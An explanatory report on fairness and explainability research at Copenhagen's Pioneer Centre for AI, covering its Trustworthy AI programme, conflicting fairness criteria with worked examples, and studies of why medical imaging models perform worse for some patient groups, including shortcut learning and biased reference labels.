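# Trustworthy, fair and explainable AI research at the Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Copenhagen

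## The centre and what it means by trustworthy AI

The Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence is a Danish centre for fundamental research in AI. It is known as P1 because it was the first of Denmark's "pioneer centres". The University of Copenhagen hosts it, and four other universities help to lead it: Aalborg University, Aarhus University, the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and the IT University of Copenhagen. Its director is Serge Belongie, a computer vision researcher who came from Cornell Tech in New York. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* puts the centre's grant at 352 million kroner (about €47 million) for 2021 to 2034, while the Pioneer Centre for AI's *The Centre* puts it at 354 million. According to *The Centre*, the Ministry of Higher Education and Science developed the pioneer centre scheme with the universities and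 five foundations: the Danish National Research Foundation, Carlsberg, Lundbeck, Novo Nordisk and Villum.

"Trustworthy AI" is an umbrella term for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on, for example because the systems treat groups fairly or because someone can explain their outputs. Two lines of work on it stand out at P1. Aasa Feragen, a professor at DTU, studies why medical imaging models perform worse for some patients than for others. Isabelle Augenstein, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, studies how to explain the verdicts of automated fact-checking systems.

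P1 divides its research among seven groups, called collaboratories, and each of the two professors co-leads one. The University of Copenhagen's *Pioneer Centre for AI* lists Feragen as co-lead of Causality and Explainability, with Sebastian Weichwald of Copenhagen and Ira Assent of Aarhus. It lists Augenstein as co-lead of Speech and Language, with Christian Hardmeier of the IT University. The other five groups work on extended reality, fine-grained analysis, learning theory and optimisation, signals and decoding, and networks and graphs.

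### Human-centric AI, and two meanings of "fair"

The centre's stated ambition is "human-centric AI". The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Vision* ties this to the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it, and to the motto "Nothing About Us, Without Us", the principle that nobody should decide a policy without the full and direct participation of the people it affects. Belongie put the idea more loosely in the University of Copenhagen's *The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI marks its official opening*, describing the centre's challenges as "high-touch, messy, deeply human problems" for which technology is only one component. Augenstein's group takes the motto fairly literally. One of the papers the centre lists under her name is a study of what professional fact-checkers need from automated tools.

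All seven collaboratories are supposed to work on four themes. Two are technical. In self-supervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data, and in novelty detection, it has to recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data. The other two themes are explainability and "fair AI".

The meaning of "fair AI" at the Pioneer Centre for AI depends on the research group. The *Causality and eXplainability* group treats it as a question about generalisation, or how a model handles cases that were not in its training data. Even a large collection of chest X-rays will have few or no examples of some combinations of age, sex, disease and scanner. A model can generalise to these cases only through inductive biases, the assumptions built into its learning method about how unseen cases resemble seen ones. An assumption that works well for common patients may work badly for rare ones, and the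 data also have biases, for instance in who got a scan. The group wants to know how the two kinds of bias interact, and it describes the resulting question, "How may we achieve fair generalization in AI?", as "fundamental, yet unsolved".

Causality matters because many systems are used in conditions that differ from those they were trained in. A model trained at one hospital may be used at another with different machines and patients. A causal model, which represents cause and effect and not only correlation, may help researchers work out which patterns should still hold in the new conditions.

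The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Speech and Language* uses the heading "Fair AI" differently, to cover research on how misinformation spreads and on dialogue systems that people could use to explore AI fairness online. Few researchers outside the centre would classify the spread of misinformation as a fairness topic. "Fair AI" at P1 is therefore a research heading without a definition of fairness.

### The Trustworthy AI programme

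Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (TrAI), one of the Pioneer Centre for AI's six *P1 Programs*, is meant to supply definitions. Its directors are Sneha Das of DTU, Pepa Atanasova of the University of Copenhagen and Rune Nyrup, a philosopher at Aarhus. Feragen and Augenstein are members.

TrAI starts from a complaint. Trustworthiness has become the guiding principle of AI policy and regulation, the Pioneer Centre for AI argues, yet it covers explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability, and researchers have little agreement on how to define or measure these technically. The programme asks three things:

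- How do the requirements vary across domains? A missed tumour and a wrong verdict on a news story are different sorts of failure, and there is no obvious reason why one standard should fit both.
- Can researchers develop unified metrics of trustworthiness?
- What are the trade-offs between the dimensions? Privacy and fairness make an easy example, since a hospital can only check how a model treats different groups if it records which group each patient belongs to.

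The directors planned three workshops. The first took place at P1 on 3 March 2026 and aimed to find out who in Denmark and the Nordic countries works on what. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Mapping the Trustworthy AI Landscape* lists nine ten-minute talks. They included Nyrup on challenges from ethics and philosophy, Nirupam Gupta on the "Byzantine generals" problem in machine learning (how to train a model jointly when some participants may be faulty or hostile), Georgina Vickery on AI in marine science, and Theresia Veronika Rampisela on whether anyone can trust the fairness evaluations of recommender systems. The first workshop was meant to produce a "living repository" of Danish expertise. The three workshops together were meant to produce a shared definition of trustworthy AI, published as a report or white paper, and Nordic consortia that could apply for EU and Danish research money.

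The later steps do not seem to have happened yet. In August 2026 the programme's description still gave the white paper as an aim. At the end of October the Pioneer Centre for AI's calendar listed a second workshop for the sister programme on data privacy, but none for TrAI. The calendar covers only coming events, so it is weak evidence about whether the second TrAI workshop had already taken place, but better evidence that the third was not imminent.

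Another P1 initiative, YODA (Yearning to Operationalize Democratic AI), is less concerned with definitions. It brings together researchers in machine learning, law and participatory design with industrial partners, and it arranged a workshop on the EU AI Act for May 2026. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *YODA Workshop* (2026) argues that the pressing questions are no longer about interpreting policy but about engineering and governance methods for "verifiable compliance". This is in tension with TrAI's premise, because a company can hardly verify that its model is fair before someone has decided how to measure fairness. However, one of YODA's discussion themes was which tools and metrics companies already use, and that may lead to a working definition faster than a white paper would.

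### What counts as P1 research

P1's list can include papers it did not fund. Any researcher or student who is in Denmark or has links to Danish research may apply to join, and a task force usually answers within a few weeks, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Affiliation*. Affiliates get invitations to talks, administrative and computing support, and a hot desk if they want one. In return, the centre asks them, especially senior affiliates, to mentor students and review proposals and papers. The centre counts 1,408 researchers and 624 publications. Its building, a former observatory in Copenhagen's botanical garden, has 60 work spaces, so nearly all of the researchers must usually work elsewhere.

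Each publication list covers one person's work across topics. The Pioneer Centre for AI's list for Aasa Feragen includes her fairness studies of chest X-rays and Alzheimer's detection, as well as papers on fetal ultrasound and the tubular networks of the pancreas.

Augenstein's main fact-checking project, ExplainYourself, for example, is funded by a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU. Her *Curriculum Vitae* dates the project from September 2023 to September 2028 and lists four PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers on it. She announced the grant in November 2022 and joined P1 as a co-lead in March 2023, so the project did not originate in P1. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, a paper on her P1 list, was accepted at a conference two months after she joined and four months before the ERC project began,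 so most of the work on it was probably done before either date.

Each of the five universities received part of P1's grant to hire PhD students and postdocs and to help recruit new faculty, and Augenstein's whole group moved into the observatory. It is harder to tell which foundation money came through P1. The Carlsberg and Villum foundations co-finance the pioneer centres and also pay for separate projects of Augenstein's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation co-founded P1 and is also a large funder of Danish medical research in its own right, so its name in a paper's acknowledgements doesn't show whether the money came through the centre. It is therefore safest to take "P1 research" to mean research by people affiliated with P1.

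Some of this research falls outside the two main lines. For example, in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), listed in the Pioneer Centre for AI's *P1 Publications*, Siddhesh Pawar, Arnav Arora, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Augenstein study how users' names shape chatbots' answers.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

TrAI's complaint about definitions is easiest to appreciate with numbers. Researchers who test a medical model for fairness have several criteria to choose from:

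- **Demographic parity**: the model gives the favourable output equally often to each group.
- **Equalized odds**: the model has the same true-positive rate in each group (the share of sick patients it flags) and the same false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags).
- **Calibration**: predicted risks agree with observed frequencies, so that of the patients given a 20% risk about 20% have the disease. As a fairness criterion, this has to hold within each group.

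Many papers also report a performance gap, sometimes called the fairness gap, which is the difference in a model's average accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups.

In an invented example, a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients from group A, 300 of whom have a certain disease, and on 1,000 patients from group B, 100 of whom have it. In both groups the model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Flagged patients get a follow-up scan, so a flag is the favourable output.

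| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 300 | 100 |
| Sick patients flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 | 90 |
| All patients flagged | 310 (31%) | 170 (17%) |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 77% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, by construction. It fails demographic parity because patients in group A get the scan almost twice as often. It also fails calibration. Across both groups, 320 of the 480 flagged patients are sick, so if the hospital printed a risk next to every flag, it would print 67%. That is correct for the hospital as a whole, but too low for group A and much too high for group B. The performance gap is two percentage points in favour of group B, a figure that doesn't show that more than half of the flags in group B are false alarms.

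The hospital could achieve demographic parity by flagging 310 patients in group B as well. Only 100 people there are sick, so it would flag at least 210 healthy patients. That is 23% of the healthy patients in group B, compared with 10% in group A, which violates equalized odds. Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity here, since it would flag 300 patients in group A and 100 in group B. This makes demographic parity an odd requirement for diagnosis, at least if the recorded disease rates are right. If doctors have missed the disease more often in group B, the recorded difference is partly an error, and equalized odds and calibration also become unreliable because both depend on knowing who is really sick.

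The clash between equalized odds and calibration does not come from an unlucky choice of numbers. Write $p$ for the share of a group that is sick, $t$ for the true-positive rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. The share of flagged patients who are sick is then

$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

Equalized odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in each group. If $p$ differs between groups and the model flags any sick patients, this share differs too, unless $f = 0$. The same argument for patients without a flag requires $t = 1$. So when disease rates differ, a yes/no model can satisfy both criteria only if it makes no errors.

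This answers part of TrAI's question about unified metrics, because fairness alone cannot be reduced to one number. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness would be worse for the patients concerned, and that decision is partly ethical. Feragen has written several papers on bias with the philosopher Sune Holm, including *Bias in context: What to do when complete bias removal is not an option*.

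### Explanations and faithfulness

Explainability poses a different measurement problem. A natural language explanation is free text a model generates to explain its output, such as a few sentences on why it rated a claim false. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output. It can be fluent, relevant and even factually correct without being faithful.

In another hypothetical case, a fact-checking model rates a claim about vaccine side effects as false, and the accompanying text cites a health agency's figures that contradict the claim. However, the model returns "false" for every claim that contains the word "cover-up", whatever the figures are. The figures may be real and may refute the claim, but they had no effect on the verdict, and the model would also rate a true claim as false if it contained that word.

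A reader cannot tell this from the text. A researcher can look for it by changing the input, for instance by replacing the agency's figures with ones that support the claim and checking whether the verdict changes. Checking the fairness criteria only requires counting outputs and outcomes in each group, whereas checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself. Readers of a fact-check do not see these experiments, and a persuasive explanation can lead them to accept a wrong verdict.

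## Why medical imaging models work less well for some patients

A hospital that finds a performance gap in its model still has to find the cause, because different causes call for different remedies. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, sort the possible causes with a standard result from statistics. For any group of patients, a model's expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

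$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible error}.$$

Bias, in this statistical sense, is the difference between the model's average prediction over many possible training sets and the best possible prediction from the scan. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. The irreducible error remains even for the best possible model, because the scan doesn't contain enough information about the disease. More scans from a group can reduce the model's bias and variance for that group, but not the irreducible error.

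A model may do badly on a group of patients because it has learned too little about them, or because their scans are harder to read. Errors in the reference labels can create an apparent performance gap between groups or hide a real one. Feragen and her colleagues have tested several possible causes, mostly in studies that list P1's grant as a funding source.

### Too few examples

One obvious possible cause is under-representation in the training data. In 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on data with different shares of women, and found that the models tended to perform worse for each sex when it was in the minority. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on MRI brain scans from a research database with 335 Alzheimer's patients and 648 healthy people.

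They drew five test sets of 100 people, with equal numbers of men and women. For each test set they drew 379 other people for training, in five versions that ranged from no women to only women. The share of Alzheimer's patients was always 34%. They then compared two kinds of model:

- A logistic regression, which is a simple formula that turns a few numbers into a probability. It used the patient's age and three volumes measured from the scan: the brain and its surrounding fluid, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex.
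- A convolutional neural network with 337,000 adjustable parameters, which received the whole scan and had to find its own features.

The share of women in the training data made no significant difference to the regression. Unexpectedly, the network performed better for both women and men when the training data included more women. The regression outperformed the network overall.

The evidence for the odd result is modest. Only three of the network's eight trends were statistically significant, all in a second test where the models had to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within five years. The 50 trained networks also shared many of their patients, so they were not independent observations.

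The researchers first suggested that doctors diagnose women at an earlier stage of the disease, which might make their scans more useful for training. A year later, Petersen and colleagues proposed that the signs of the disease may be the same in both sexes but noisier in men. If so, training on a woman's scan could improve the network more than training on a man's, even at recognising the disease in men. These papers don't test either explanation directly.

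When the team divided patients by age instead of sex, the results were closer to what Larrazabal had found. Accuracy for patients aged 73 or younger rose as their share of the training data grew. The regression was about seven percentage points more accurate for these patients when it was trained only on them than when it was trained on none of them. A simple model therefore does not always protect against the effects of unbalanced data.

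### Anatomy

Under-representation does not fully explain the chest X-ray results either. For some diseases, Larrazabal's models did worse on women even when all the training images came from women. One possible reason is that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lungs, a problem that affects radiologists too, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out. Feragen, Melanie Ganz and Sune Holm had raised this possibility in 2021.

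In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, with Feragen as senior author, tested that explanation on two public datasets, NIH (112,120 images from 30,850 patients) and CheXpert (190,299 images from 64,224 patients). Some patients had more than a hundred images, so the researchers kept one per patient. For each disease, they trained separate models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and repeated this for ten random splits of the data.

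For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better on men in the NIH data, whatever the share of women in the training data, but better on women in CheXpert. The researchers then cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gaps remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, regardless of which dataset the models were trained on.

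The cropping experiment is not conclusive on its own, since it also removes part of the lungs and leaves other anatomical differences in place. The reversal is more convincing, because women's anatomy presumably doesn't differ much between the two datasets. Weng and her colleagues concluded that something about the datasets caused the gaps, but they could not identify it.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason why models detect pneumothorax less well in some patients. They searched automatically for sets of images on which the models did poorly. The models did poorly on patients who had a pneumothorax but no chest drain, and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so the models had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Drains were not equally common in male and female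 patients, so relying on them can make a model less accurate for one sex than for the other.

### Shortcuts

This kind of error is dangerous because the patients who most need the model to work are those whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet, and they have no chest drain.

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on patients with and without a drain, but these patients will differ in other ways too. It would be better to compare two images of the same patient that differ only in the drain. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, produce such images artificially. To remove a pacemaker from an X-ray, for example, their method works as follows:

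1. It adds noise to the X-ray until the noise partly obscures the image.
2. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, removes the noise step by step.
3. At each step, a classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
4. In the later steps, the method restores the original image wherever the two differ very little, so that the edit stays local.
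5. The diagnostic model under test then receives both images, and the researchers measure how far its prediction moves.

The third step used to be slow. The classifier needs a clean image, but the image is still noisy at that point, and an earlier method generated a complete new image at every step to get one. The new method estimates the clean image directly:

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\bar{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

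Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ measures how much of the original signal remains. This cut the time for 1,000 photographs of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

To check that the method detects shortcuts, the researchers built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with a disease also had the shortcut feature. At 50% the feature carries no information about the disease. The table gives the average change in predicted probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the method removed or added the feature.

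| Diagnosis and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler in the photo | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

An ordinary test can make a biased model look more accurate than it is. The fully biased pacemaker model had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same bias as its training images, but 0.58 on balanced images. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

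The numbers in the last column should ideally be close to zero. A change of 0.12 in a model with no reason to use pacemakers suggests that the editing itself disturbs predictions, so the 0.15 at 75% seems to be weak evidence that the model uses them. The direction of the changes is more informative. Removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by an average of 0.40 in the fully biased model and 0.14 at 75%, but made almost no difference at 50%.

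The image generator may have learned the same false association as the diagnostic model, so it may remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker. The method also requires someone to suspect a particular shortcut and label examples of it first.

### Hiding sex or race from the model

Networks can often detect a patient's sex and race from a scan, and these are harder to edit out than a pacemaker. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network could recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays even when doctors could not. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layers compute a prediction from that list. Glocker and colleagues later found that in networks trained only to diagnose disease, these representations differ between demographic groups. Both teams warned that a model that encodes race could use it to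 discriminate, for example by relying on a link between race and diagnosis that holds only in the training data.

An apparent solution is to train models whose representations contain no information about sex or race. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Write $z$ for the representation, $a$ for the patient's group and $y$ for the true diagnosis. The argument goes roughly like this:

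1. If a model does not encode the group, its representations have the same distribution in every group: $p(z \mid a) = p(z)$.
2. The model computes its predictions from $z$ alone, so the predictions also have the same distribution in every group. This is demographic parity.
3. As in the hospital example, even a perfect model violates demographic parity when disease rates differ. The representation in a perfect breast cancer model must therefore carry information about sex.
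4. A fair model may therefore have to encode the group, which means that invariance is not necessary.
5. When a disease looks different in two groups, a model can make their representations match only by processing similar patients differently according to group. Invariance can thus require unequal treatment, which means that it is not sufficient.

The third step sets a minimum level of error. When a yes/no model satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in two groups must add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are sick, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

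A weaker kind of invariance requires representations to match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis: $p(z \mid y, a) = p(z \mid y)$. This allows for different disease rates and implies equalized odds. However, it also forces risk scores to have the same distribution among sick patients in every group, and likewise among healthy patients. If sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, the model cannot give them the higher scores they should have. The model also cannot be calibrated within each group if disease rates differ, except in degenerate cases. Developers can get equal error rates without these side effects by constraining only the final yes/no decisions.

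A third option is to ask whether the prediction would change if the patient's sex were different and everything else stayed the same. This is closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but someone has to decide what "everything else" includes. Sex affects torso shape, organ size and the way some diseases develop. Making a model insensitive to all of these brings back the problems of the weaker invariance, while making it insensitive to only some requires a reliable causal model. The researchers knew of no one who had done the latter in medical imaging.

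They concede that milder penalties, which only discourage a model from encoding more about the group than it needs, may be useful. They also suggest that encoding could help patients who fall between the usual categories, because a model can learn relevant physiology as a matter of degree, though they call this view highly idealised. The argument that encoding is not unfair in itself is convincing, but it does not resolve Gichoya's and Glocker's worry, because a model that encodes race may still use it badly.

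It therefore matters whether a model uses the information it encodes. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), by researchers at DTU, P1 and the University of Copenhagen, introduces a test for this. A network's final layer has a list of weights for each possible answer, which can be treated as a direction in the space of representations. The researchers freeze the rest of the network, train another final layer to predict something else, such as the scanner, and compute the cosine of the angle between the directions for the two predictions. A value near zero suggests that the predictions rely on different features.

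They tried this on a network that identifies body parts in fetal ultrasound images. The scanner model was easy to predict from the network's representation, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the cosines were close to zero. When they used a biased training set in which most images of each body part came from one scanner, the directions moved closer together. The effect was strongest in a network trained to predict both body part and scanner.

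A high value on this test doesn't show whether the network uses the scanner to identify the body part or the body part to identify the scanner. Two perpendicular directions can still give correlated predictions if the underlying features are correlated, so a low value doesn't prove independence. The study also provides little evidence about race, because the AUROC for ethnicity was only 0.59 and the network had therefore encoded hardly anything about it that it could have misused.

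### Calibration in small groups

Comparing groups is difficult even when researchers agree on the criterion. They usually measure calibration by sorting patients into bins by predicted risk, comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of patients who turn out to be sick, and averaging the differences. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) warn in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that this method makes a model look less well calibrated for small groups than it is.

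If every patient in a bin has a true risk of 20% and the model correctly predicts 20%, the share of patients who have the outcome will still differ from 20% by chance. The difference is typically about one percentage point with 1,000 patients and about ten points with ten patients. The measure counts differences in either direction as errors, so they don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore seem unfair to a minority simply because the minority is small.

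Petersen and his colleagues combine two existing corrections. One subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. The other uses as many bins as possible while the observed risk still rises from bin to bin. In simulations, the combination depended less on group size than the alternatives did. The researchers also recommend giving a confidence interval for each group. In a dataset of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, the intervals for small groups were so wide that they could say almost nothing about fairness. A model of depression risk, based on more than 400,000 people, allowed clearer comparisons.

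The warning also applies to imaging, although neither case involves images. In the MRI study, each of the five test sets of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people had only 50 women and 50 men.

According to the paper, calibration and equalized odds conflict when both apply to the same output, as in a model that only gives yes/no answers. But a model that produces risk scores can have calibrated scores in each group and still lead to decisions with equal error rates.

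### Levelling up and levelling down

If one group's scans are harder to read even for the best possible model, an algorithm can equalise performance only by making the model worse for everyone else. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) illustrate this "levelling down" with a cancer screening system that works less well for Black patients. The hospital can first adjust the system to find more cancers among Black patients, though this also produces more false alarms. Once further improvement would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital can still narrow the gap by making the system worse for white patients, without helping anyone.

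Petersen and colleagues reject levelling down in medicine and recommend remedies that address the cause of the gap. They suggest collecting more scans if a group has too few, adding another measurement if its scans are less informative (such as a hormone test where hormone levels matter), and getting better labels if the existing ones are poor. They argue that equal performance is achievable in most medical applications, but they give no count to support "most" and admit that it may take a long time. In the meantime, hospitals have to decide whether to use a model that is known to work less well for some patients. The case against levelling down is also weaker when a model distributes something scarce, because another group can then gain what one group loses.

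Some newer training methods seem to avoid the dilemma. *EQPO* (2025) describes one that gives some demographic groups more weight. Compared with a standard method, it improved results for 25 of 33 groups, including majority groups. On CheXpert, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 24% for women and 34% for men, so improving results for both groups evidently does not necessarily close the gap between them.

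A group at King's College London has done more to match the remedy to the cause. Its segmentation models, which mark the chambers and muscle of the heart in MRI scans, were less accurate for Black patients. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024) found that a network could predict race with high accuracy from the full scans, but only at about chance level from images cropped tightly around the heart, so the difference lay mostly outside the heart. *Study shows how to mitigate racial bias in AI* (King's College London, 2026) points in particular to fat under the skin and artefacts created by the scanner.

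Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) then compared ways to reduce this bias in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*. They deliberately trained models on unbalanced data from 15 Black and 4,221 white people. The table shows the median Dice score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's.

| Method | White | Black |
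|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Automatic cropping | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| Automatic cropping and oversampling | 0.958 | 0.941 |

Oversampling, which shows the model the 15 Black people's scans far more often, removed almost the entire gap and barely worsened results for white patients. But it is a generic remedy that doesn't require knowing the cause. Cropping, the remedy based on the diagnosis, improved results for both groups and cut the gap by more than half, though the remaining difference was statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers can reduce a gap without making the model worse for the better-served group, but weaker evidence that they need to know the cause first.

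The results differed again at St Thomas' Hospital in London, where the researchers tested the models on 30 white and 54 Black patients. Even the model with no remedy had no significant gap between the groups, and oversampling alone made it slightly less accurate for both. Cropping improved accuracy for both groups, and adding oversampling to automatic cropping improved it further. King's College London reports no significant racial bias for any approach in this test, but the paper shows that oversampling combined with crops based on experts' outlines left a significant difference in favour of white patients.

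## When the reference labels are biased

All of these comparisons depend on reference labels, the outlines or diagnoses that researchers treat as correct. If the labels are less accurate for one group of patients, the model learns the errors during training. Auditors then test the model against labels with the same errors, so they count it as correct when it repeats them.

Segmentation is especially prone to this problem because outlining a tumour in a 3D scan takes an expert a long time. Many datasets therefore include outlines drawn by a model, with or without an expert's corrections.

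### Dice scores, noise and bias

To compute a Dice score, researchers count the pixels that lie in both the model's outline and the reference (true positives, TP), only in the model's (false positives, FP) and only in the reference (false negatives, FN):

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

If both outlines contain 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 160/200 = 0.80.

Errors in the reference labels lower this score even when the model is right. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels and the model marks exactly those. If the annotator left out 20 pixels at the edge, the model scores 160/180 = 0.89. If the annotator added 20 pixels, it scores 200/220 = 0.91.

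Label noise is random error. If some outlines are slightly too wide and others slightly too tight, a network trained on many scans can still learn roughly where the edge is. More data of the same kind will not average out label bias, in which the errors are systematically worse, or in a different direction, for one group. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) added artificial errors to outlines of brain tumours. The networks were fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones.

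### Age and breast tumours

In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) tried to separate the effects of bad labels from those of difficult scans. They used MAMA-MIA, a public dataset of MRI scans from 1,506 breast cancer patients. Each scan has two outlines of the tumour, one from a neural network and one from experts. The researchers divided the patients into three age groups: up to 40 (349 patients), 40 to 55 (754), and 55 or older (400).

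They first scored the machine outlines against the expert ones. Quality rose with age, but age explained only about 1% of the variance. A companion audit, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), gives average Dice scores of 0.81 for the youngest group and 0.86 for the oldest. Both papers also report that the youngest group reached "high performance" only 70% as often as the oldest. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because the companion audit defines high performance as a score in the top quarter, which roughly 21% of the youngest patients and 29% of the oldest reached.

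The researchers then trained new models on 349 patients from each age group, so that unequal numbers could not explain a gap. They varied the outlines used to train the models and those used to score them.

| Trained on | Scored against | Up to 40 | 40 to 55 | 55 or older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Expert labels | 0.7304 | 0.7333 | 0.7703 | 0.0399 |
| Expert labels | Machine labels | 0.6941 | 0.7104 | 0.7500 | 0.0559 |
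| Machine labels | Expert labels | 0.6797 | 0.7132 | 0.7458 | 0.0661 |

The first two rows describe the same model. An auditor who had only the machine labels would overstate its performance gap by 40% (0.0559/0.0399 = 1.40). The researchers call this the "biased ruler" effect. The model in the third row really is less fair, with a gap 66% larger than in the first row. Training on machine labels lowered the average score by 0.051 for the youngest patients and by 0.025 for the oldest.

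Scores vary a lot between patients, so these figures are imprecise. Judging by the standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the first gap would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.07. The paper gives no interval for the increases. According to the paper, flawed labels could mask poor performance, but in this experiment they exaggerated the gap.

The researchers ran two further experiments to find the cause of the gap that remained with expert labels. In one, they replaced expert labels with machine labels in one age group at a time. They describe the gap as stable, but it was 36% larger after the swap in the oldest group (0.0571) than after the swap in the youngest (0.0419). That is slightly less than the 40% they treat as a major finding in the comparison above.

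Another measure, the demographic parity difference, hardly changed after the swap in the oldest group, going from 0.080 to 0.078. Here it compares the shares of patients with a Dice score above 0.8. Since the two measures disagree, the rise may be due to chance. The test was weak in any case because the swap changed little. The researchers swapped labels only where two radiologists had rated the machine outline "good" and it already closely matched the expert outline.

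In the other experiment, they gave every age group the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases, and the gap was still 0.0361. They conclude that younger patients' cases are qualitatively harder, not just more often hard. Tumours in the youngest group were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, which is consistent with that conclusion. But the experiment used only two levels of difficulty, so the hard cases in one group may be harder than those in another.

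The expert labels also depend partly on the machine's output. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024) explain in *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations* that for 1,095 of the 1,506 patients, the experts corrected the machine's outline instead of drawing their own. Some of the machine's bias may have survived these corrections, so the real gap could differ from 0.0399.

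There is also some evidence that the tumours themselves do not cause an age gap. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from teams around the world on 516 patients in Spain, Poland and Lithuania, and found no systematic difference by age.

### When biased labels hide a gap

Machine labels had a different effect in MRI scans of the neck. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored one model's outlines of vertebrae and discs in 76 scans against expert labels and then against a second model's labels. The average Dice score rose from 0.897 to 0.973. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they made similar mistakes.

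The difference between the best and worst age groups shrank from 2.7 Dice points (hundredths) with expert labels to 0.6 with machine labels. Yet 11 of the 63 tests for group differences, all for age, were significant with machine labels, and none were with expert labels. With machine labels, scores within each group varied so little that the tests detected even a trivial difference. An audit should therefore report the size of a gap as well as its significance.

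Biased labels can exaggerate or hide a gap, depending on how far the model reproduces their errors. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on 30,000 photographs of faces in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They left the men's outlines intact and shrank a growing share of the women's. They measured overlap with IoU, the number of pixels inside both outlines divided by the number inside at least one.

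| Women's outlines shrunk | Apparent gap in IoU (points) | Real gap in IoU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

When half the labels were shrunk, the model often still drew full outlines for women, which disagreed with the shrunken labels. When all of them were shrunk, the model drew shrunken outlines too, so the audit showed almost no gap even though the real gap was at its largest.

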